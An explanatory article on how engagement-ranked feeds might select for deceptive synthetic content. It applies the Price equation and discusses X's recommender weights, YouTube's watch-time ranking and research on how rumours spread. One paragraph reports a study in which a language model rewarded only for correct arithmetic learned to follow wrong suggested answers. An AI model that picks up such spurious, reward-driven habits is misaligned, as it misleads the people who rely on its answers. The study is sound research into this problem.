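# How engagement-ranked feeds select for deceptive synthetic content

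## How can a ranked feed select content, and how is selection measured?

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform puts together for each user. A recommender is the system that chooses and orders those posts. It scores every candidate post, usually from predictions of engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and watch time that the platform records. A high score increases a post's reach, the number of people who see it. Producers are the people, firms and automated accounts that make or repost content. Most platforms show producers how each post did, and many producers plan the next one accordingly.

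Producers now also have generative models, which turn a short instruction into text, pictures, sound or video. Synthetic content is content made entirely or mostly by such a model. Much of it is harmless, but some is deceptive, meaning it is likely to cause a false belief about the world or about its own origin, whatever its maker intended. A generated picture of a flooded street deceives viewers who take it for a photograph, even if its maker only wanted a dramatic image.

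Some researchers treat the interaction between producers, recommenders and audiences as a kind of evolution. The comparison goes back at least to 1976, when the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for an idea that spreads and changes somewhat as a gene does. Selection here means change in what circulates because some variants (competing versions of a post, a story or a format) leave more copies or imitations than others. It can happen without anyone intending it. If deceptive posts draw more reactions than accurate ones, a recommender that ranks by engagement will give them more reach, producers will imitate them, and their share will grow. Nearly every step in that chain, including whether deceptive posts do draw more reactions, is an empirical question.

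### How a feed meets the conditions for selection

Natural selection needs variation (members of a population differ), unequal success (some leave more descendants than others) and inheritance (descendants resemble their parents).

Producers supply the variation that a feed selects from, and generative models have made that variation easier to produce. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, studied 153 TikTok and Instagram accounts that post only or mainly AI-made material. They describe these accounts' method as "brute force", a term borrowed from the news site 404 Media, because the producers post in bulk and hope that a few items take off. In June 2025, roughly a quarter of the top 30 TikTok search results for hashtags such as #health and #history contained synthetic imagery, and accounts of this type had posted over 80% of it.

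The recommender makes some videos spread more than others. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, cites a comparison of political videos on TikTok and YouTube in which early engagement on TikTok strongly predicted wider diffusion, while account size mattered little. An unknown producer's twentieth video can therefore spread further than an established channel's, so making many attempts is a sensible strategy. Payments widen the gap between successful and unsuccessful videos. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays mainly for virality, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about low-grade AI content; as of August 2026, the benchmark was 100,000 views in 30 days.

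Selection requires both reach and something that carries the traits of the most successful posts into later ones. If a million people watch a video but nobody imitates it, next month's posts will look the same as if the video had never existed.

### Four routes of inheritance

The simplest route is imitation by other people, who see what does well and make more of it, or follow a theory about what does well. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research on such theories and reports that creators often believe the algorithm promotes posts with many views, likes and comments, so they ask viewers to reply. Some believe that provocative material has an advantage and change what they make accordingly. A mistaken theory works as well as a correct one for inheritance, which only requires that the next post resemble those its maker considered successful. Platforms can influence what creators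 make. In the economic model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a recommender that shows only posts above a minimum quality leads able creators to put in just enough effort to meet that minimum, while less able ones give up.

A producer can also inherit from their own past by repeating what brought a reward. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three hobby forums. They fitted a model from research on animals in Skinner boxes, where a rat presses a lever faster when food arrives more often, and found that people behaved similarly. On Instagram, the wait before the next post was about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when a user's recent average of likes was high rather than low. Popular people might post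 more anyway, so the team also ran an experiment in which 176 participants could post memes for 25 minutes. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts in the half of the session when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than in the half when it earned 10 to 19.

That is good evidence that likes drive posting, but it concerns only the timing of posts, and a user who posts sooner may post something quite different. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that a mixture of reward learning and habit fitted their posting better than either alone, with habit carrying more weight among the most frequent posters.

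In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined whether feedback affects the content of posts. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and ran it over 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, their model predicted 2 to 3% more outrage from that user on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for feedback on the user's other tweets, so it does not just reflect the general rise in activity that Lindström and Turner measured. They also found that users matched the level of outrage normal in their network, even after accounting for the users' own politics, which is the imitation route again. The 2 to 3% effect is small, though it can compound. Because the study measured outrage rather than deception, it is an extrapolation to say that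 likes for deceptive posts lead the same user to post more of them.

The reactions a platform displays partly determine what producers post next. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) simulated producers who learn from reactions and found that these producers generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could see counts of likes but not of dislikes.

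Recommenders provide a third route when engineers train them on records of past engagement. Such a system predicts high engagement for new posts that resemble past successes. It doesn't make content, but it passes on the earlier posts' advantage to similar ones, including those whose makers never saw the originals.

Finally, a feed can select content through the generators that produce it. A producer can paste ten successful posts into a prompt and ask for an eleventh, or adjust the model to make similar posts more likely. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues more generally that populations of language-model agents meet all the conditions for natural selection. A new generation begins when users drop an agent that does worse than their neighbours' agents, or when a provider changes the prompt or the underlying model. Automated accounts can read the view counts,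 then generate and publish the next batch without anyone looking at the posts.

### Engaging, persuasive, false, deceptive

A ranked feed selects directly only for what its score measures. Four properties of a post are easy to confuse. A post is engaging if people react to it, persuasive if it changes what they believe or do, false if a claim in it does not match the facts, and deceptive if it is likely to leave people with a false belief.

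A post can be false, deceptive or synthetic without being all three. A headline from a well-known satirical site is false but deceives few of its regular readers. A genuine photograph from an old war deceives nearly everyone when it is posted as if taken this morning. A generated portrait of a great-grandmother with her birthday cake may make no claim worth checking but still mislead people about where it came from. Fact-checkers would catch the satirical headline more readily than the portrait.

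Engagement and persuasion also diverge more often than the public debate about misinformation assumes. Acerbi disputes the common view that exposure to a false post changes minds. In the evidence he reviews, political misinformation circulates mostly among a small group who already agree with it and share it to show which side they are on. A post can therefore be widely imitated while persuading almost no one. Measures of engagement can also differ from each other. On the BBC's website, the kinds of article people read most and the kinds they shared most were not positively correlated. Articles about accidents and disasters were the most read, while those about science, technology and social welfare were the most shared.

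The main reason to expect selection for engagement to favor deception, according to Acerbi, is that someone who invents news can shape it to attract the most attention, while a reporter has to work with what happened. Acerbi also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that reliable outlets seek the same reactions, so their content may differ only slightly from that of unreliable ones. Emotional or sensational posts get likes whether or not they are true. The effect of selection therefore depends on the size and sign of the correlation between deceptiveness and engagement, which can be specified exactly.

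### The Price equation

George Price published it in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. It splits any change in the average of a trait, between a set of ancestors and a set of descendants, into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains selection using songs and the singers who learn them. In a ranked feed, the ancestors are this month's posts and the descendants are next month's imitations of them.

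- z is the trait of a single post. For deception, let z be 1 if the post is deceptive and 0 if it is not. The average, z̄, is then simply the share of posts that are deceptive, and Δz̄ on the left is the change in that share.
- w is the post's fitness, the number of imitations it leaves. Its average over all posts is w̄.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if deceptive posts leave more imitations than the rest, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if deception makes no difference to the count. Dividing by w̄ turns it into a change in share. This term measures selection.
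- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a post's imitations, on average, and the post itself. E(w Δz) averages that difference over all posts, counting each post as many times as it has imitations. This term measures transformation, the change that happens because people alter content when they pass it on or imitate it.

Each post contributes w imitations with average trait z + Δz, so the deceptive share among the imitations is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. By the definition of covariance, E(wz) equals Cov(w, z) + w̄z̄. Substituting this and subtracting the old share z̄ gives the equation. The derivation requires no assumptions about genes, minds or algorithms, so the formula also applies to feeds.

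The selection term measures different things depending on how w is defined. If w counts views instead of imitations, the term measures reach, as the gap between the share of posts that are deceptive and the share of views that go to deceptive posts. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a simulation study that uses the equation, notes that cultural fitness has many conflicting definitions; one could tie it to wealth, for instance. The study also splits the covariance further, into a part between groups and a part within them. On a platform made up of communities, this would distinguish a trait that spreads within each community from one that spreads only because the communities that favor it are growing.

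### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical feed has 100 posts, of which 10 are deceptive and 90 are accurate. Each deceptive post is imitated 1.5 times on average, and each accurate post 1.0 times. Imitations of deceptive posts are also deceptive, while 2% of the imitations of accurate posts become deceptive, perhaps because the imitator drops a qualification or substitutes a generated picture.

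Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.05. The covariance between fitness and deceptiveness is E(wz) − w̄z̄ = 0.15 − 0.105 = 0.045, and 0.045/1.05 = 0.043, so selection adds 4.3 percentage points to the deceptive share. Transformation adds another 1.7 points because 2% of the imitations of accurate posts are deceptive, which contributes 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.02 = 0.018, and 0.018/1.05 = 0.017. Together, these raise the deceptive share from 10% to 16%. A direct count gives the same result, since 100 posts leave 105 imitations, of which 15 descend from deceptive posts and 1.8 are deceptive imitations of accurate posts, and 16.8 out of 105 is 16%.

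Suppose an observer knew only that the share had gone from 10% to 16%. Quite different histories would fit:

| Imitations per deceptive post | Imitations per accurate post | Imitations of accurate posts that turn deceptive | Selection | Transformation | New deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2% | +4.3 points | +1.7 points | 16% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7% | 0 | +6.0 points | 16% |
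| 0.8 | 1.0 | 8.5% | −1.8 points | +7.8 points | 16% |

In the bottom row, deceptive posts become more common even though accurate posts leave more imitations. Nettle makes this point with simulated populations of 1,000 singers. Songs grew simpler over 20 generations at almost the same pace whether learners preferred simple singers, chose singers at random and forgot the difficult parts, or preferred virtuosos and forgot even more.

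A change in ranking would have a different effect in each row because it acts on w. It could remove most of the rise in the top row but would do nothing useful in the middle one. In the bottom row, the difference in imitations was already limiting deception, so a reform that only evened out imitations between the two kinds of post would increase it.

### Selection or transformation?

Theorists of culture have argued for decades about whether selection or transformation explains more of cultural change. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) describes both positions. One school, which borrowed its mathematics from population genetics, holds that people copy fairly faithfully and that change comes from their choices of what and whom to copy. They favour prestigious people, common practices, or content with built-in appeal. The other school, closer to cognitive science,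 holds that people seldom copy at all. They rebuild a story or practice from what they understood and remember, and tend to change it in the same ways as other people do. Dan Sperber and others call the forms towards which these reconstructions drift "attractors".

Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, defends the attractor side with the example of a photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. If each copy is fed back in, the page eventually turns black. From then on the machine seems to work perfectly, since every black page yields another black page. On this view, faithful transmission may show only that the content has already reached the form people would have given it anyway. If the same holds for feeds, a rumour that circulates word for word may have become shareable through earlier retellings, before any recommender ranked it.

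Mesoudi thinks selective copying and biased alteration coexist, and built a small model to show how hard they are to tell apart. Each individual holds a trait value between 0 and 100, and the population starts near 10. Newcomers either copy the best value available, with some probability, or copy at random. They then alter what they copied, with or without an upward bias. Either selective copying or the upward bias can take the population to 100 on its own, so a rising curve doesn't prove selection. Mesoudi faults a study of English past-tense verbs for assuming that it does. The model offers one way to separate the two processes, because selective copying works faster in large populations, where the best available example is likely to be better. Platforms with hundreds of millions of users are very large populations, which is some reason to take selection seriously there.

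He also warns against equating the second term with transformation, because the term also includes changes in the surroundings. This matters for deception, since whether a post is apt to mislead depends on who sees it and where. A parody video fools nobody on a comedian's own page, but the identical file may fool thousands if someone reposts it without the name and the caption. Its z has then gone from 0 to 1 with no change to the video itself.

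The richest data on this question predate generative AI. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) traced 4,087 memes through more than 460 million copies on Facebook, most of them from 2009 to 2011. Facebook had no share button at the time, so people spread a text by pasting it into their own status, and could edit it when they did. Users posted the main version of one meme, which began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", over 470,000 times. About 11% of this meme's copies introduced a change.

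Adamic and colleagues call an 11% rate of altered copies modest. Acerbi, who gives the figure as an average over memes, calls it extremely high and counts it as evidence for transformation. Both descriptions can be defended. Nearly nine copies in ten were exact, but errors accumulate along a chain, at a rate too high for a gene to persist. If each step has an 89% chance of being exact, a text has only a 31% chance of surviving ten steps unaltered.

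The direction of change is more informative than its rate, and it doesn't fully support either school. For most memes, the popularity of the variants matched a Yule process. In that model, every existing copy has the same chance of producing another, a fixed fraction of new copies contain an edit, and no variant is better than any other. A few variants still become very popular because they started early. The model predicts a power law with an exponent near 2, and the largest memes averaged 2.01, so most edits were probably neutral. The variants also showed no sign of the convergence on one ideal wording that we would expect from a strong attractor.

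Some variants show selection against that neutral background. Those with a line like "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will" averaged 11 copies, compared with 7 for variants overall. Wordings such as "paste if you agree" were associated with two to three times as many copies as other versions of the same meme. Other edits look deliberate, and selection then sorted them by audience. The health-care text appealed to liberals. A version rewritten to complain that "government taxes and spends" spread among conservatives, while another that demanded beer for all leaned only slightly to the right. People wrote these edits for friends they knew, and the edits bear little resemblance to random mutation.

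Acerbi bases his current position on cases like this. He argues that exact copying now takes no effort, so fidelity explains nothing, and that we should instead explain why a person picks one item out of millions and usually reworks it, to gain attention or standing or to show loyalty. This is persuasive about producers, but it doesn't rule out selection, because reworking what did well is one way that unequal success shapes the next generation. Facebook also later added a share button, which let people reshare a post instead of remaking it. Resharing keeps the text fixed, so the transformation term shrinks to changes of context, whereas the term can be large when people remake a post by hand or with a generator. Experiments that pass a story from person to person isolate transformation, because every version leaves exactly one descendant and nothing can be selected.

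### What the equation leaves out

The Price equation accounts for a change that has already happened and does not forecast future changes. Nettle calls it a tautology, though not as a criticism, because it only rearranges the observed change. Using it requires a complete record of parents, offspring and traits. If the rates in the worked example stayed constant, the deceptive share would go from 16% to 24% and then 33%, but the equation does not imply that they will. Audiences may grow wary as deceptive posts become common, or the platform may change its score.

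Records of which post derives from which can be hard to obtain. The platform logs the parent of a reshare, but somebody has to judge which earlier post an imitation derives from, and a video may borrow its script, music and joke from different places. Parentage is even harder to assign when a post comes from a generator trained on millions of posts. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to the effect that something with too many parents has no parents at all, in which case w has no definite value and neither term can be computed.

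Even a complete record would not establish what caused the covariance. Some of it will be luck, as the Yule process shows. If one of a hundred equally good videos happens to take off, and it happens to be deceptive, the selection term for that week is positive. Averaging over many posts removes the effect of luck, but it does not remove confounding.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that when developers train a language model by rewarding some of its answers, the average level of any trait in the answers obeys the Price equation, with w now the factor by which training raises or lowers an answer's probability. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism. In one simulation, the reward depended only on a hidden quality, yet a second trait rose when it was positively correlated with that quality and fell when it was negatively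 correlated. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two out of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Unlike the second trait in the simulation, following the suggestion did help the model earn the reward during training.

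The same thing can happen with the 100 posts above. Suppose surprising posts leave an average of 1.75 imitations and unsurprising ones 0.75, whether or not they are deceptive. Suppose also that three quarters of the deceptive posts are surprising, compared with one quarter of the accurate ones. Deceptive posts then average 1.5 imitations and accurate posts 1.0, as before, and the selection term is again 4.3 points. But correcting the falsehood in a post while keeping it just as surprising would not change how many imitations it left.

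## What does a recommender's score reward?

People can imitate only the posts they see, so the score that determines who sees what affects every later step of selection. Most platforms keep their scores secret. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have released parts of its recommender's code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It first did so in March 2023 and has published several newer versions since January 2026. The code for its default feed, For You, is therefore the best available evidence of what a platform rewards.

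### How X turns predictions into a ranking

In 2023, X built each user's feed in four steps, which Li and Gao reconstruct in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). It first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A light ranker, which was a simple logistic regression, narrowed these down. The rest went to the heavy ranker, a neural network that took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each post it estimated how likely this user was to reply, retweet, like or react in various other ways. Finally, X multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results:

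S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The probabilities (p) are forecasts, and the weights (w) are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 the company set the weights at 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, though they may have changed during that year. An early reading of the code in NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* valued a reply at 27 retweets, while Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 13.5 among revised weights.

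On 20 January 2026 X released a new version that, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, dropped the hand-built features and used a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by xAI. X still described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions, but it did not publish the working weights until 13 August, in a release covered by Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The table compares them with the 2023 weights. The 2023 figures for negative feedback and reports come from PostEverywhere, a vendor that summarises X's documentation.

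| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet (now "repost") | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Quoting the post | none | 5.0 |
| Copying its link | none | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (any negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X has kept adjusting these numbers. Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by about the start of December 2026, a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had moved to −55.72.

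X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of reactions it has already received. Many people misread the large negative weights in August, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to explain the difference. According to Antipov, the probability is on average over a thousand times lower for a report than for a like. At exactly a thousand to one, reports would take 0.234 off a score for every 0.5 that likes add.

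### Two posts compared

Suppose X has to rank two hypothetical posts for the same user.

| | Reply | Retweet | Like | Score with 2023 weights | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.135 + 0.030 + 0.050 = 0.215 | 0.050 + 0.030 + 0.050 = 0.130 |
| Post B | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.162 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.177 | 0.060 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.075 |

B is a fifth more likely than A to draw a reply, which had by far the highest weight of the three reactions in 2023, but B still ranks below A. The cut in the reply weight increases A's lead from 21% to 73%. With the other two weights unchanged, B would rank first only if X's reply weight were above 32.5.

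A small difference in negative reactions could reverse the order. With the August weights, A would lose its lead if X expected about one more report per 4,250 viewers for A than for B. A viewer's suspicion that a post is fake can lower the post's score through reports and other negative reactions. But someone who takes a generated photograph for a real one has no reason to report it, so the score can penalise deception only when viewers detect it.

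X adjusts the scores after adding them up. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the August code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. If several posts by the same author are competing for a place in the feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones fall towards a floor of 25%. That restrains a producer who posts in bulk from one account, but not one who spreads the same posts over twenty accounts. X can also lift a new post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in some feeds, which gives it a small trial audience whose reactions help decide whether it goes further. By December, according to Mick, authors with up to 50,000 followers could benefit, and early likes determined which of their posts X tried out. Separate filters deal with spam, malicious links and impersonation, but none of these adjustments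 depends on whether a post is accurate.

### Engagement fungibility

In an additive score, quick reactions can replace effortful ones at a fixed rate, a property Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility." With the 2023 weights, 27 likes could replace one reply, so a post whose predicted reply rate fell by one percentage point kept its score if its predicted like rate rose by 27 points. With the August weights, a 10-point rise was enough. With the December weight for likes, it would take about 7 points, assuming that a reply still counted for 5.0.

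A weighted sum trades replies against other engagement at the same rate whether a post provokes a long discussion or gets no replies. Li and Gao prove that any scoring rule with constant exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Changing the weights therefore changes how much a reply counts, but it cannot make replies a requirement, as a threshold could.

Li and Gao's explanation of misinformation adds a psychological assumption from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They count likes and retweets as fast, because each takes one click and often no reading, and replies and quotes as slow, because the user has to read and write something. If unreliable content draws mostly fast reactions, an additive score lets those reactions make up for the lack of slow ones.

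To test this, they used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election from 4.3 million accounts, published between May and November 2024. They classified each post by the websites it linked to. About 0.82% linked to low-credibility sources, meaning publishers that fact-checkers rate as unreliable, and 1.38% linked to mainstream news outlets. The other posts, nearly 98% of the total, got no clear label. Links are a rough measure of deception, because an unreliable site can publish a true story, and a generated image posted without a link gets no label.

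Li and Gao then compared low- and high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. Excluding likes, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility posts. The average counts were closer than those percentages, with 1.6 replies and 3.7 retweets on low-credibility posts and 2.1 replies and 3.2 retweets on high-credibility posts. Both kinds got about eight likes. Including likes, replies made up roughly 12% of reactions to the average low-credibility post and 15% of reactions to the average high-credibility post.

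Li and Gao built a simulator to estimate what would happen under a different score, which can't be learned from observed posts. They trained a smaller version of the heavy ranker to predict replies, retweets, likes and quotes from 18 features of a post and its author. The simulator gives each post exposure in proportion to its score, so a mid-range post gets about 101 views. Around 78% of posts get no reactions. For the rest, the expected number of each reaction is the post's exposure multiplied by the predicted probability of that reaction. The actual numbers vary randomly, enough that a few posts do far better than the others.

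The simulated posts averaged 8.9 replies and 16.0 total reactions, compared with 8.2 and 17.9 in the real data. Neither difference was statistically significant, and neither were the differences in the share of replies and the time at which replies peaked. But Li and Gao had set three of the simulator's parameters to reproduce the pattern of reply counts, which partly explains the match on replies. View counts are a better test because they were not used in that tuning. In the simulator, low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the exposure that went to labelled posts, close to the 20.6% they had received on X. However, the simulator spread attention too evenly. The top tenth of posts received 82.5% of all exposure, compared with 98.1% on X.

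When Li and Gao put the August 2026 weights for replies and quotes into the simulator, the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source did not change significantly. The order of posts barely changed either (rank correlation 0.995). This suggests that most posts with a high chance of likes also have a high chance of replies, so Posts A and B are probably unusual.

Among posts with equal engagement, the simulated ranker gave low-credibility posts an average score of 3.9 and high-credibility posts 4.4, so fungibility did not put low-credibility posts ahead in these data. Li and Gao claim that low-credibility posts would do even worse if X required slow reactions. That leaves open whether false posts get more reach overall.

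### Does a reply show thought?

A quick insult and a careful correction both count as replies. Both raise the predicted chance that similar posts will get replies, which can raise those posts' scores.

Li and Gao's own data give some reason to doubt that replies are a sign of reflection. Reply-heavy engagement correlated most strongly with the number of user-made lists an author appeared on and the author's follower count. Famous accounts may attract people who want to answer back or be noticed. Li and Gao matched posts on engagement but not on follower count, so some of the difference between 33.0% and 46.4% could reflect who links to mainstream news. Angry or disgusted language was associated with only a slightly higher share of retweets relative to replies.

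The company has its own doubts about replies. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) reports that in July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said missing data had made the reply section feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". In November X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies. Labeled posts are supposed to get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched the rule on. Another check looks for "llm slop", which includes AI-written replies under the posts of large accounts.

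A dubious post can draw replies by starting an argument. A generated picture that everyone believes may draw likes and few comments, while a less convincing one fills up with people pointing out the mistakes and others defending it. A high reply weight would favour the second picture. Even so, the score still lets likes replace replies at the same rate, whatever the replies contain. Li and Gao also tried three other ways of dividing reactions into fast and slow, and each time a rule that required slow reactions narrowed the gap between unreliable and reliable sources. Their evidence supports requiring slow reactions much more than it supports treating replies as a sign that a post is accurate.

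### Watch time

Likes, replies and reports require the viewer to do something, but a platform can also record how long someone looks at a post. X's 2023 formula apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this omission in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, arguing that optimising for such signals amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at, even if they would never share it.

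X has since added the signal. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the August code adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second the user is predicted to spend on it. At that rate, 125 seconds add as much as a certain like. Likes are seldom certain, so less time is usually enough to match one. If the predicted seconds enter the sum unscaled, post B would overtake post A once the user's predicted time on it was 14 seconds longer.

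Short-video feeds rely far more on viewing time, because each video fills the screen and many viewers swipe on without pressing anything. *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (Smith, 2021) describes an internal TikTok document with a simplified version of the company's score. The score was a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time. Because the terms are added, as they are in X's score, seconds of viewing can make up for missing likes and comments at a fixed rate.

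YouTube's engineers turned to watch time partly because of deception. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, observed that ranking by clicks promotes deceptive videos that viewers open and then abandon. They trained their ranker on records of past recommendations, counting each one that the user ignored once and weighting each one that the user clicked by the time spent watching. The model then learns a quantity close to

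total watch time ÷ number of ignored recommendations

The score is a video's total watch time divided by the number of times it was recommended but not clicked. When clicks are rare, this is roughly the average watch time per recommendation. Suppose YouTube recommends two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 10 seconds on average, so its score is 1,000 seconds ÷ 900 = 1.1. The second gets only 40 clicks, but viewers stay for two minutes, so its score is 4,800 seconds ÷ 960 = 5.0. The second video ranks higher, even though the first got more clicks.

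Ranking by watch time works against videos that don't deliver what their thumbnails promise, but not against false stories that viewers believe to the end. Switching from clicks to watch time should therefore change which deceptions do well, and could favour those that take viewers longest to see through.

### What engagement ranking amplifies in practice

Which posts rise depends on how people react as well as on the weights, so researchers cannot identify those posts from the weights alone. They can do so by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which lists the latest posts from the accounts a user follows.

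Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit that Li and Gao cite. They found that the ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. A high score is therefore a poor guide to what people say they want. The audit measured hostility rather than deceptiveness.

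People may still spend more time on such a feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations.

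The switch also moved an index of political views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. In the raw figures, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other side. These effects are modest, though they emerged over only seven weeks.

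Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. X has published no weights for parties or newspapers, so this tilt may come from how users react or from other parts of the system. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, points out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code directly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. He considers the newer code less transparent than it first appears.

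Switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one kept much the same political views as those who stayed. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, because this group was three times the size of the group that started on the chronological feed. The two groups may differ, since people on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default. But Gauthier and colleagues also found a mechanism that fits the asymmetry. Of the participants who switched the algorithm on and let the team see whom they followed, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the political activists they had found through it. Followed accounts fill a chronological feed and supplied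 about half of the candidates for the algorithmic one, so an account that had once scored well stayed in these users' feeds without having to score well again.

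## Does false content get more reach than true content?

Engagement-ranked feeds select for deception only if deceptive posts spread more than others. Several studies have measured something close to this difference in spread. Some found it positive and others negative, mostly because they compared different things.

### Rumours on Twitter, 2006 to 2017

The best-known evidence that falsehood spreads further than truth comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The researchers began with the verdicts of six fact-checking sites. When someone replied to a tweet with a link to one of those sites, they traced the original tweet and everyone who retweeted it. They collected about 126,000 cascades, or unbroken chains of retweets from a single tweet, involving some 3 million people.

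True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. These figures count people who took part in a cascade, not people who saw it. The accounts that spread falsehoods had fewer followers and were less active, so large audiences don't explain the gap. In a model that controlled for such differences, false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Removing suspected bots did not change the main results. Twitter mostly listed tweets in chronological order until 2016, so the study is better evidence of what people chose to pass on than of what a recommender promoted.

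The main limit of Vosoughi and colleagues' study is how stories entered the sample. A true story was included only if someone had doubted it enough to check it, which excluded most routine news, such as football scores. The researchers therefore collected a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. An algorithm identified the rumours, and three students judged whether they were true. The results were nearly identical, so fact-checkers' choices are unlikely to have produced the original finding. But both samples consist of rumours, so the study doesn't compare the reach of falsehoods with that of ordinary news.

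The answer also depends on what is counted. More of the true rumours than of the false ones were posted independently by over 1,000 people, with each post starting a separate cascade. A true story can therefore reach many people through many small cascades. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours had more shares each than false ones. They give it less weight because it was smaller and predated the rise of false news after 2013.

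### Larger cascades, similar shapes

False stories on Twitter also seemed to spread differently, through longer chains of people and less through single large broadcasts. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports a similar difference on the Chinese platform Weibo. However, cascades that reach more people usually have longer chains too. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander compared false and true cascades of the same size from the same Twitter data, and the differences in shape almost disappeared.

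A simple model shows why. Let R be the average number of further people who share a story because one person shared it. If R is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Suppose R is 0.5 for a true story and 70% higher, 0.85, for a false one. The true story's cascades average 2 people and the false story's average 6.7. The expected number of people ten steps from the start is R¹⁰, or about one person per thousand cascades for the true story and one per five cascades for the false one. The two stories spread by the same process and differ only in R, but someone who looked only at depth might conclude that false stories spread by a different process.

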